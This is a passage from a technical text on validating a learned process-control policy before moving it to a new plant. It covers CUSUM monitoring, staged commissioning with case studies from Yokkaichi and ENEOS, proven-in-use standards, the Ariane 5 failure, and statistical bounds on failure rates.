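Residuals are never exactly zero, so engineers have to decide how large a residual must be to justify action. The simplest rule is to act on any residual beyond three standard deviations. This catches large errors quickly but can take a long time to catch small, lasting ones.

A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) adds up the deviations instead. Let y be the latest residual, measured in standard deviations from its normal average. The chart keeps two running sums:

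C⁺ = max(0, C⁺ + y − k)

C⁻ = max(0, C⁻ − y − k)

Subtracting the slack k at every reading stops ordinary noise from building up. An alarm sounds when either sum exceeds a limit h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift to be detected, because this gives the shortest delay for a given false-alarm rate. The next table, from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of readings before an alarm with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

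| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the simple rule, with fewer false alarms. The simple rule is slightly faster for very large shifts, and many engineers use both.

At one reading a minute, a false alarm every 465 readings means about three a day, and operators would soon ignore the alarms. The number of readings between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to 9.5 reduces false alarms to about one a month and lengthens the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10 readings to 19.

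If plant A's model is the reference and the random error is 0.5 points, a 5-point valve step on plant B would trigger the chart's alarm after about 12 minutes with h = 5 and 14 minutes with h = 9.5. The early negative residuals are too brief to trigger it at either setting.

These figures depend on knowing the standard deviation. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows that the usual estimate, from 25 small groups of readings, is more than 10 per cent too low about a tenth of the time. An estimate 10 per cent too low would cause a false alarm about every 200 readings instead of every 465.

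The figures also assume that successive residuals are independent. In a process plant they seldom are, because a slug of cold feed affects many readings in a row. The sums then wander further by chance, and false alarms become more frequent. Reading the sensor every second makes this worse. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) describes two common remedies. Engineers can model the dependence and chart what is left over, or they can allow for it when they estimate the chart's parameters. With the first, the charted numbers no longer have an obvious physical meaning, so an operator may find an alarm harder to interpret.

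### Oscillations need a second chart

On plant B, the policy typically fails through a growing temperature oscillation, which a CUSUM designed for lasting shifts detects less well. In a 16-minute cycle, the residual is positive for eight minutes and negative for the next eight, so each sum rises and then falls. The residual's amplitude is about 70 per cent of the temperature's. Ignoring noise, a chart with h = 5 would still raise an alarm once the temperature swings about 1.2 points either side of the set-point, more than four hours before an ordinary temperature alarm set at 3 points.

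The chart can also detect an oscillation that a clamp hides. With the ±3.125-point clamp from the previous section, plant B's swings of about 1.3 points stay below the temperature alarm but are just large enough to trigger a CUSUM with h = 5. Raising h to 9.5 avoids nuisance alarms, but the chart then misses these swings, and the oscillation could continue indefinitely without an alarm.

A second CUSUM, for the spread of the residuals, avoids this conflict. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes one that tracks

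(√|y| − 0.822) / 0.349

which rises when the residuals become more scattered, even if their average stays at zero. With a slack of 0.25 and a limit of 6, it detects a 50 per cent increase in standard deviation after about 19 readings. The clamped oscillation increases the residuals' standard deviation by roughly 65 per cent, so this chart should catch it within half an hour or so. Its false alarms come every 251 readings at that setting, so engineers would have to raise this limit too, but a persistent increase in scatter will still cross a higher limit eventually.

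### Choosing a reference for a learned policy

Most learned policies, unlike MPC controllers, have no plant model to supply the predictions, so engineers have to run a separate reference model alongside them. The two obvious candidates test for different things.

The first reference is the simulator in which the policy trained, or a model of plant A. Residuals from this reference measure how far plant B is from the conditions in which there is evidence that the policy works. They don't show whether that difference matters, since the chart would also raise an alarm on the delay-only plant, where the policy is stable. Mallick and colleagues similarly note that MPC predictions can get worse without control getting worse, so judging a controller by prediction error alone may be too strict.

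The second candidate is a model fitted to plant B during the plant test. It is better for detecting later fouling or a sticking valve, but its residuals don't show whether the policy suits plant B in the first place. If the model is accurate, the residuals stay small even when the policy drives the temperature into ever larger swings, because the model predicts those swings. An engineer who monitored only these residuals might mistake small values for evidence that the policy is suitable. Running both references avoids this mistake. The engineer can also simulate the policy on the fitted model to check whether the loop settles.

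If residuals from plant B's own model start to grow, the natural response is to refit the model. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) lists signs that new parameters won't be enough. For example, the errors may stay large after refitting, or the estimates may jump when the data window moves slightly. Either could mean that the plant has a delay, an extra lag or some valve behaviour that the model's equations leave out. The limit kθ < 6.28 would then also be unreliable.

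### Novelty detection on the policy's inputs

Novelty detection checks whether new data resemble a reference set, and it needs no model of the plant. Lu and colleagues, for example, train a classifier on fitted models. An engineer could train the same kind of classifier on the inputs the policy received during training or at plant A. An alarm would then mean that the policy is acting on inputs unlike any in that set, on which nobody has tested its behaviour.

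The example policy has two inputs, the error and the accumulated error. If plant A normally runs with its valve 48 per cent open and plant B needs only 30 per cent, the accumulated error on plant B must settle 72 point-minutes lower to hold the valve there. A novelty detector would probably flag the shift on the first day. The engineer should take the alarm seriously, because the network may be working in a different linear piece, where its gain is not 2.5. But the fault may be only an offset, which the engineer can correct by changing the valve's starting position.

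Once someone makes that correction, the detector might miss the real problem, which is Plant B's early swings. The swings consist entirely of ordinary values in an unusual order. An error of 1 point, for example, is ordinary on both plants, and so is the accumulated error that accompanies it. To detect the swings, the classifier would need sequences of recent inputs and valve movements, and covering those sequences would take far more reference data.

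How unfamiliar a condition is also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. The controller may handle a new feedstock easily, yet a cold morning like those it has seen before may be enough to start the swings on plant B.

### What a quiet monitor proves

If the residuals on a new plant stay within their limits for a month, the strength of this evidence depends mainly on how far the inputs moved. When plant A's model is used to monitor a plant with a gain of 1.6, a lasting valve movement of 0.2 points shifts the residual by 0.12 points. If the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is less than the CUSUM's slack, so the chart would probably go a long time without an alarm despite a 60 per cent gain error. Shifting the residual by one full standard deviation takes a lasting valve movement of 0.83 points, or 5 points if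 the gain error is only 0.1.

A log of alarms is therefore poor evidence unless it comes with a log of valve movements. An engineer can use the two together to work out the smallest mismatch that the monitor would have caught. They might show, for example, that there was no gain error above 0.2 in March, whereas an absence of alarms alone could mean that the valve hardly moved. Occasional small set-point changes make an absence of alarms more informative and cause little disruption on most plants, though some operators will object, as they did at the ore mill.

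Even a well-excited month covers only the conditions that occurred in it. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) treats mismatch as a map with a value for every combination of plant state, model state and input, and notes that knowing the whole map would amount to knowing the plant exactly. Normal operation reveals only a small part of this map. If a valve is linear between 25 and 35 per cent open and sticky below 10, a year of residuals at 30 per cent open does not show the mismatch during a shutdown. The policy may also behave differently during a shutdown, and the monitor can provide evidence of this only once the shutdown has begun.

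### Detection delay and the time left to act

A monitor protects a plant only if its alarm leaves enough time to act, and that time varies greatly between faults. Heat exchangers foul over months, so a method that needs a day of data or a three-day wait is fast enough. Waiting for persistent evidence makes sense there because it avoids refitting the model after every brief disturbance.

The swings on plant B grow slowly enough to leave hours for a response. Lu and colleagues' alarm requires nearly two hours of abnormal estimates, during which the swings grow by less than half, so it would probably be in time if it detected the fault. The three days that Mallick and colleagues wait would be far too long. The swings would double about twenty times in that period if nothing stopped them, so the valve would be hitting its limits well within the first day or two.

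In the previous section's example, with the steam valve stuck 20 points too far open, plant B's trip valve has to close within about 6.3 minutes. If the residuals are computed from plant A's model, with the measured valve position as the model's input, the CUSUM alarm sounds after about 4 minutes. The operator then has just over 2 minutes, which is not much time to work out what the alarm means and act on it.

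The alarm could also mislead that operator. After 4 minutes, plant B has not started to warm, while plant A's model predicts it should already be 3.6 points hotter. The residual is therefore strongly negative, and the vessel appears too cold just before it overheats. An operator who responded by adding steam would make the overheating worse. The automatic trip has to remain the protection against faults this fast, and it should act on the temperature itself, not on the residual.

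## Commissioning in stages, from advice to full control

Engineers seldom let a new controller run a whole plant on its first day. They start where a mistake would do little harm and extend the controller's authority as results come in. A learned policy can go through the same stages as any other controller, but some stages change the feedback loop, so a good result there may be weak evidence of how the policy behaves in full control.

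### The usual sequence

Projects name the stages differently, and many merge or skip some. The table lists criteria an engineer might set for the example policy on a new vessel.

| Stage | Question | Start when | Move on when | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory test | Does the installed software compute what the trained policy computes? | Nobody will change the weights any more | Commands match the original, and every simulated fault triggers the fallback | Repair and repeat |
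| Site test | Are the signals right, and can the policy control a plant like this? | The existing controller holds the plant steady | Ranges, directions and timing are correct, and the highest plausible kθ is below the limit | Keep the existing controller |
| Simulation with plant data | Does the policy settle on a model of this plant? | The model predicts data that engineers did not use to fit it | It settles for every plausible gain and dead time | Retrain or rescale the policy |
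| Advisory mode | Do experienced operators find the advice sensible? | Operators know how to judge and refuse it | Someone has explained every refusal | Ignore the advice |
| Restricted authority | Does the real loop settle? | The fallback works on this plant | The margin at this level is large enough for the next | Reduce authority or switch back |
| Full control | Does the loop stay stable as conditions change? | The margin at full authority is adequate | This stage has no end | Return to the last level that worked |

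In a factory test, engineers at the supplier's works connect the controller to a simulated plant. They run recorded readings through the installed policy and compare its commands with those of the original network, which catches simple faults such as a missing unit conversion. They also freeze a reading or cut a cable to check that the fallback takes over. If the simulated plant is a copy of plant A, though, a pass only shows that the policy still works on plant A.

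The site test uses the real instruments and includes the loop checks and step tests described earlier. Plant B ought to fail this test because its measured kθ could be anything from 5.25 to 7.65, and the limit is 6.28. That result would be a reason to stop commissioning. The later stages are mainly meant to catch differences that the site test missed.

Simulation with plant data can mean two different tests. In a replay, the policy receives recorded readings, and engineers compare its commands with what the operators did at the time. A year of records covers a full year of weather, which a short trial can't. But the recorded temperatures result from the old controller's actions, so a replay can't show where the policy's own actions would have led. To find that out, engineers have to connect the policy to a model of the new plant and run them together. With plant B's gain and dead time in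 the model, a simulated day would be enough to reveal the instability, since the swings would grow about a hundredfold.

That test is reliable only to the extent that the model is accurate. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, tell developers of software for diagnosing worn equipment to verify a simulator fully before using its data. The advice applies at least as much to a controller.

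### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber, and its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies butadiene, one of the raw materials, by distillation. The fullest account of how a learned controller took over part of this work is a Control Global article based on a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in the company's production technology department. Yokogawa supplied the controller, ran the conference and sponsored the article. Most other details come from Yokogawa's announcements.

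Sakura's team looked for a process that needed frequent operator actions, had a clear control objective and useful data, and affected quality and energy use enough to be worth the effort. They did not want to replace PID or model-based control where these worked well. They chose a column where operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain and snow made this harder by suddenly changing the air temperature.

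The project began in August 2020, when the business still belonged to the chemical company JSR. The engineers built a dynamic simulator of the column and trained a policy on it with FKDPP. Yokogawa (2022) says the plant model came from design information, while Control Global mentions actual plant data. The team may have used both. A model based only on design information would leave out fouling and worn valves.

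In the engineering review that followed, the team checked the policy against past operating data, asking whether it was stable and what it did when problems occurred. With live data, they also asked whether the product was within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training. These questions are the closest the published accounts come to criteria for each stage, and the accounts give no numbers for them.

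For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The policy then set the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The limits and interlocks described earlier stayed in force, and the team had planned how to respond to a malfunction. Nobody took over manually during the 35 days, and the column made no off-specification product.

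The absence of takeovers is a little less impressive than it sounds. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were told no, which is partly why there were no takeovers. That decision may well have been right, but the number of calls would be more informative than the number of takeovers.

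After a maintenance shutdown, a new version of the policy "with even higher stability" went into service in April 2022. Yokogawa (2023) reported the following March that the controller had stayed stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C between seasons. The controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it. According to Sakura, by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, through daily changes in feed and regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

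At least two sets of weights probably produced that record. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, yet the plant switched to a new version after the shutdown in early 2022. The announcement may refer to a later shutdown, or the old version might have kept working and the team improved it anyway. Staff were also working on another version to hold the level within about 2 per cent of its target instead of 5. They sensibly planned to go back to the current version if the new one didn't work.

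### What the Yokkaichi accounts leave out

The accounts omit the column's gains and dead times, any stability margin, any bound on the mismatch between the simulator and the column, and the number of recommendations the operators refused during the six months. The policy's stability margin may be very wide, and four years of operation make a very narrow one unlikely. But an engineer with a second butadiene column could copy only the procedure, because the accounts give no figures to compare that column with.

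The published safety assessment also describes an earlier stage of the project, which the council summarised with six other cases in *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (March 2021). At that stage, the system only suggested settings, and an operator decided whether to use them. The developers had trained it on simulator data, planned to test it on the past year's data from the real equipment, and limited its outputs to the equipment's safe range.

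Under the guidelines, the level of risk avoidance a system needs depends partly on whether a person can intercept a bad output, so a system assessed as an adviser may need a stricter level once it moves the valves itself. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa says the company verified the model by referring to the government's guidelines, but he does not say whether this covered direct control. The check was also not very independent, because a manager from each company had served on the committee that drew up the guidelines.

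### Fadhili, one section at a time

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, Yokogawa optimised a gas-treatment unit one section at a time. The unit uses an amine solution to remove acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, then regenerates the solution with steam. According to Yokogawa's October 2025 announcement, the work took three phases, after which several coordinated agents controlled the core of the process. Initial results showed 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less power use and far fewer manual interventions. These savings are provisional because a detailed evaluation was still under way.

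The project shows that engineers can reuse an algorithm on a very different plant. It provides no evidence about moving a trained policy, because Yokogawa trained these agents on a simulator of Fadhili itself.

Adding agents one section at a time limits the damage a bad agent can do, but each new agent changes the plant that the earlier ones control. Suppose plant A shares a steam main with a neighbouring vessel. Opening plant A's valve by one point warms plant A by one point, but it also cools the neighbour, whose agent opens another valve to compensate. If spent steam from that valve warms plant A by a further 0.6 points, plant A's gain for slow movements rises from 1 to 1.6, although its equipment is unchanged. Engineers therefore have to retest the earlier agents whenever a new one starts.

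### Advisory mode tests a different loop

In advisory mode, the policy's commands reach the plant only if a person enters them. Suppose plant B's existing controller keeps running the plant and the operators only read the advice. The temperature stays near its set-point, so the policy receives small errors and recommends modest corrections. Its bad corrections never reach the vessel, so the swings they would cause never start, and the trial could run for years without revealing the instability.

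The advice can also look wrong when the policy is fine. Suppose the existing controller is a PI controller with a gain of 1 and an integral time of 10 minutes, and colder feed requires 2 points more steam. By the time the temperature returns to its set-point, the accumulated error has risen by 20 point-minutes. The example policy multiplies this by 0.25 and recommends opening the valve by 5 points instead of 2. The policy would make the same mistake on plant A.

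Engineers can fix this by continually resetting the policy's accumulated error so that its recommendations start from the valve's actual position. They must also do this at the handover to closed loop, or the valve will jump by 3 points when the policy takes over. As with windup, this is difficult if the network keeps the accumulated error in its own memory.

If the operators accept every recommendation, they close the feedback loop again, but it runs more slowly than the policy is meant for. Suppose they enter the example policy's advice on plant A every 15 minutes and leave the valve alone in between. A correction that was right for the first few minutes then stays in place far too long. Eventually, each new correction goes in the opposite direction from the last and is twice as large, so the policy fails on plant A, where it normally works well. On plant B, each correction would be nearly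 three times as large as the last.

The six-month trial at Yokkaichi was probably more informative than this. Operators there already moved the valves about every 15 minutes, so entering the policy's settings by hand may not have slowed the loop much. If they accepted nearly all the advice, and the policy was designed to act about that often, the trial came close to closed-loop control. The published accounts don't give the acceptance rate or how often the policy was designed to act.

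Advisory mode is still useful, because operators know things about plant B that the policy doesn't. One might object that opening the valve by 5 points to correct a 2-point error would eventually heat the vessel by 8. Engineers should therefore record the reason for every refusal. The number of refusals is less informative, because operators may refuse a good action that is unfamiliar. Yokkaichi's staff say their controller sometimes moves the valves in ways humans would never think of, and that they learn from watching it.

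### Half the gain can hide the problem

The simplest way to restrict a policy's authority is to multiply its valve movements by a fraction. At half authority on plant B, the product that determines stability falls from 6.4 to 3.2, well below the limit of 6.28, so the loop is stable. A month of smooth operation at half authority is good evidence about a policy with half the gain, which the owner could reasonably keep, but it does not justify raising the authority to full.

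The next table shows how plant B would respond to a sudden change of set-point if the policy keeps behaving like a PI controller. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable.

| Authority | Product | Overshoot, as a share of the set-point change | Size of each swing relative to the one a cycle earlier | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 | 30% | 8% | 1.96 |
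| 75% | 4.8 | 70% | 44% | 1.31 |
| 90% | 5.8 | 94% | 78% | 1.09 |
| 100% | 6.4 | 110% | 105% | 0.98 |

Going from half to full authority doubles the gain. The gain margin at half authority is only 1.96, less than the required factor of 2, so one careful measurement there is enough to predict the failure at full authority.

The engineer can measure the margin by fitting a gain and a dead time to the response, since a deliberate set-point change supplies the excitation that routine operation lacks. Even without a fit, plant B's response would look suspicious. At half authority, plant A moves to a new set-point without overshoot, while a 5-point change on plant B overshoots by 1.5 points, three times the standard deviation of the random error in the earlier examples.

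If the engineer wants a gain margin of at least 2 at every level, the margin at the current level must be at least twice the factor by which authority will increase. Doubling the authority therefore requires a margin of 4. At half authority, Plant A has a margin of 6.28, well above this requirement. Plant B has slightly less than 2, so its authority should not be raised. The third vessel, with a central estimate of 3.6 for kθ, has a margin of 3.5 and could go up to about 87 per cent authority. Since the estimates are uncertain, the engineer should instead use the largest plausible kθ, which limits that vessel to about 69 per cent.

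Raising the controller's authority in small steps also gives a warning while the loop is still stable. On plant B, the swings take noticeably longer to die out at 75 per cent authority than at 50, and at 90 per cent they are clearly a problem. An engineer who went straight from 50 to 100 per cent would miss these signs.

Deliberate set-point changes also save a lot of time at full authority. On plant B, a small disturbance takes three and a half hours to double, but a 2-point set-point change makes the temperature overshoot its target by 2.2 points within about eleven minutes. Judging the response takes an hour or two at each level, so the whole series would take a day or two. For the example policy, these tests would provide better evidence of stability than six months of advice.

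At half authority, the policy has to output 10 points to move the valve by 5, so the accumulated error has to be twice as large as usual. This may push the network into a linear piece that it seldom uses at full authority. A failure at half authority could therefore have a cause that disappears at full authority, and a success could come from a piece with an unusually low gain.

A narrow clamp limits how far the valve can move but leaves the gain unchanged, so instability can appear, but only in swings of limited size. In the earlier example, the ±3.125-point clamp holds plant B's swings to about 1.3 points. If someone checks the valve record, this tests the full-gain loop while keeping the disturbance to the plant tolerable. A sensible order would be to start with half the gain, then try full gain inside a narrow clamp, and widen the clamp last. Yokkaichi's rule-based limits resemble a clamp,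 but the published accounts do not mention a stage with reduced gain.

### Seasons, loads and feedstocks

A margin measured in one week applies only to the conditions of that week. Suppose the third vessel heats a liquid that flows through it, with a gain of 1.2, a dead time of 3 minutes and a time constant of 10 minutes at full production. If the flow falls to 60 per cent, the same steam heats each litre more, and the liquid takes longer to reach the thermometer. The gain, dead time and time constant all rise by two thirds, the gain to 2, the dead time to 5 minutes and the time constant to 16.7 minutes. The policy, which was comfortably stable at full production, becomes unstable. Engineers would have to repeat the set-point changes at the lowest load to discover this, and a plant may run at that load for only a few weeks a year.

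The 35 days at Yokkaichi were all in winter, so that run alone would have been weak evidence about the summer. The year that followed covered all the seasons, but with a new version of the policy.

In another Japanese project, which included a feedstock change, ENEOS Corporation worked with the AI company Preferred Networks at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, using a different system from Yokogawa's. Preferred Networks describes a two-day trial in which the system adjusted 12 valves on a butadiene extraction unit. The companies planned to extend the system to other units and refineries afterward. It has run the butadiene unit continuously since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023).

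Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024) reports that a crude distillation unit with 13 controlled valves followed in January 2024. ENEOS (2024) published results from a period when the refinery switched that unit from one crude oil to another, and says that the system kept the unit stable. A planned switch is a much better test than waiting for the feed to vary by chance, because engineers can schedule it for a day when extra staff are available.

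Few owners will keep a policy at half authority for a whole year to see every season. They can instead approve full control for the loads, feeds and temperatures that the tests have covered, and have authority reduced automatically outside that range. The council's summary describes a similar requirement for the ENEOS and Preferred Networks system, which has to indicate when it is operating outside the range of its training. For a policy moved from plant A to plant B, the range should come from the tests on plant B, because a feed that was common in training may still be new to plant B's equipment.

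### Rules for going back

Engineers should set the conditions for reducing the controller's authority before each stage begins, so that the wish to defend a successful trial doesn't influence them. For the example policy, one rule might be to reduce authority whenever a swing is more than half as large as the one a cycle earlier. On plant B, this rule would permit 75 per cent authority and stop the trial at 90 per cent, before the loop became unstable. The control system has to apply the rule automatically or alert an operator at once. A daily review would be too late, because at full authority the swings can grow a hundredfold in a day unless a limit stops them.

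Operators also need permission to switch the policy off without asking. At Yokkaichi they had the means to do so, yet some phoned first. The delay did no harm because the column was behaving well, but on a plant where a fault develops quickly, the call could use up most of the time available to respond.

New weights should also go back through the sequence, although the site test need not be repeated if the plant is unchanged. An updated policy may perform better on average but have a higher gain near the set-point. Simulation on the fitted model and a day of set-point changes would reveal the higher gain, and the previous version can remain installed as the fallback during these tests.

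## The first plant's operating record and the safety argument for the second

Four years of good control on plant A support moving the policy to another plant, but less than most people would expect. Even on plant A, four years without a failure rule out only fairly frequent failures, and the evidence is weaker still if the new plant may be harder to control.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is

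e^(−λT)

If λ were 3/T, the probability of T clean hours would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. After T clean hours, an engineer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the continuous-running counterpart of the earlier bound for random trials.

The 35-day run at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one failure every 12 days. Four years without a failure would lower the bound to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure every 16 months. Lowering it to 10⁻⁵ per hour would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years.

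Safety engineers often need failure rates of 10⁻⁵ or lower. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related control systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) explains the target failure rate at each level for a function that works continuously. The next table combines these targets with the rule of three.

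| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Clean years needed on one plant |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 |

(Ladkin attaches 90 per cent confidence to 300,000 hours and 95 per cent to 460,000. The formula gives 95 and 99.)

A policy that only regulates temperature, with a separate trip behind it, doesn't have to meet these targets. They are still useful for comparison because they show that four years, though long for a control project, is short for a safety claim.

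A lower confidence level shortens the wait. At 70 per cent, the 3 in the formula becomes 1.2, and 14 years without a failure would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. At the original confidence level, a single failure raises the 3 to 4.7 and lengthens the wait. Ten plants running the same weights would collect 300,000 hours in under three and a half years, but adding their hours together makes sense only if each plant is about as hard to control as the one the claim concerns.

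The operating hours must also come from a single version of the policy. Yokkaichi's staff replaced the version used in the 35-day run, so its 840 hours can't be added to the new version's total.

A more basic difficulty is that λ depends on the plant as much as on the policy. A policy with frozen weights fails when a situation arises that it handles badly, not through wear, so λ is the rate at which such situations occur. On plant B, almost any disturbance starts a growing swing, and without a clamp the loop would fail within a day or two. That failure rate is several hundred times the rate that four years without a failure on plant A would appear to rule out.

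### Proven in use and prior use

Two standards set conditions for relying on an operating record. Both were written for equipment in safety systems rather than for learned temperature controllers, but their conditions make a sensible checklist.

IEC 61508 calls a safety argument based on operating history "proven in use". The International Electrotechnical Commission's contents list for the 2010 edition places the requirements in clause 7.4.10 of part 2. According to a summary by the consultancy Cristal Standards (2026), the equipment needs a documented, stable operating history in an environment that matches the intended one. Its design must not have changed significantly during that period, and the users must have recorded, classified and investigated its failures. The clause number may change, since *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025), from the European electrotechnical standards body CLC,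 is a draft of a new edition.

The process industries' own standard, IEC 61511, uses the term "prior use". In clause 11.5.3 of part 1, IEC (2016) asks for evidence about the manufacturer's quality management, the exact identity of the device, its performance in similar operating environments and the amount of experience. Each device must have a specified revision number. If anyone changes the device, someone has to justify still relying on the old evidence.

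The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a guide from a British industry group, calls the requirements of both standards "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, a log of operating hours, records of software revisions and evidence that the application is clearly comparable. Few owners of a learned controller would have all of these unless they had planned for them from the start.

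An unchanged design is the easiest condition to meet when a policy moves from plant A to plant B, because an engineer can compare the two sets of weights number by number. The engineer also has to compare everything around the weights, such as the sensor range and the interval between readings. Similar operating conditions are much harder to establish. The earlier edition, IEC (2003), describes these conditions more clearly as "operating profiles and physical environments". Two vessels can share a building, climate and feed and still give the policy very different sequences of readings.

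Under IEC 61511, the first plant's record still counts when conditions differ. For programmable devices such as logic solvers, the computers that decide when to trip a plant, clause 11.5.5.3 requires the user to identify every difference and assess it by analysis and testing. For a policy, this means the plant test and the stability calculation. The record reduces how much other evidence is needed, but it doesn't replace measuring the new plant.

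A note to clause 11.5.3.2 of the standard also warns against treating prior use as statistical evidence, because credible failure rates typically require far more operating experience than a prior-use claim does. Clause 11.4.9 requires a confidence level of at least 70 per cent for reliability data.

An owner can't use a good operating record to justify moving the policy into the safety system. For a programmable logic solver accepted on prior use in a SIL 2 application, the assessment must show that the system "does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". The 2003 edition had almost the same wording. The owner can still run a learned policy in the ordinary control system.

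### Similar conditions are a weak requirement

Ladkin thinks IEC 61508 is too lenient about software because it requires only "sufficiently similar" use, and illustrates the problem with a hypothetical temperature sensor. A hundred of these sensors have together run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The supplier then has to switch to a newer model of a supporting chip, and checks very carefully that it behaves like the old one. It sells the updated sensor to another plant, where conditions are still within the sensor's specification.

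At the old plants, the air around the sensor was usually about 100°C and reached 500°C only when something went wrong. The operators then shut the plant down, which restarted the sensor's software. At the new plant, the air reaches 500°C for a few hours every day. The new chips send error signals more often in such heat, and the software can handle four simultaneous signals only twice before its log overflows. The log never overflowed at the old plants because a restart always came first. The sensor at the new plant fails about every two weeks, although the rule of three had put the rate below one failure in 19 years.

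If plant A shuts down every evening and the policy's accumulated error is reset each morning, a slowly growing oscillation has only a few hours to develop. Years of such days would be poor evidence of how the policy would behave at a plant that runs around the clock.

Ladkin concludes that a statistical claim needs the same distribution of inputs in both places, a much stricter condition than staying within the same specification. The claim also needs every failure to be detected. This requirement is easy to overlook because unrecorded failures make a record look better. If plant A's staff notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/T to 6/T, which is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour after four years. A temperature oscillation that a clamp holds below the alarm level could go unrecorded for years.

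### Ariane 5 flight 501

The best-known failure of this kind was the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a navigation unit that engineers had reused from Ariane 4 with practically the same software.

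One part of that software aligned the unit's sensors while the rocket stood on the launch pad. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a countdown interrupted in its last seconds could resume quickly. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this, but the engineers kept the function so that both rockets would have the same software. The Board presumes they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

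The function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had stopped a twentieth of a second earlier, so it couldn't take over. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go.

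The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4, so no trajectory of that rocket could trigger the fault, although the software had always contained it.

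A suitable test would have revealed the fault, but the navigation unit's specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory. The simulations of the whole flight used software in place of the real unit, partly because the engineers considered the unit already fully qualified. The Board disagreed that earlier use on Ariane 4 could validate it for the new rocket. It recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and listing the code's implicit assumptions so that engineers could check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

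That recommendation applies to a steam-heated vessel, although the numerical details don't. The example policy depends on a dead time of a few minutes, a time constant close to 10 minutes and a valve that opens when its signal rises. An engineer has to identify such assumptions and check each one against the new plant. A fallback controller copied from plant A might fail on plant B for the same reason that the backup unit failed.

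### Combining the record with other evidence

The rule of three uses only the length of the record. An engineer usually knows more, for instance from a plant test or a simulation, and Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge with the record. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before taking the record into account, and then gives more weight to the rates that make the record likely.

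If all rates are equally likely at first, T clean hours make the probability of another t clean hours

T / (T + t)

If all failure rates are considered equally likely beforehand, five weeks without a failure give a five-in-six chance of a sixth, and four years without a failure give an even chance of four more. Few engineers consider all rates equally likely, and a different prior gives different probabilities.

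Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by requiring only a few statements about the prior from the engineer. It then finds the lowest confidence that results from any prior consistent with those statements. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the worst-case prior must be consistent with the assessor's beliefs but need not describe them.

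*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended the method to an unchanged self-driving car in a new environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give a numerical example, in which a car that has driven safely in winter moves on to summer. The same arithmetic works for a policy that moves between plants. Let X₁ and X₂ be the probabilities of a failure on a random day at the old and the new plant. The engineer makes three statements:

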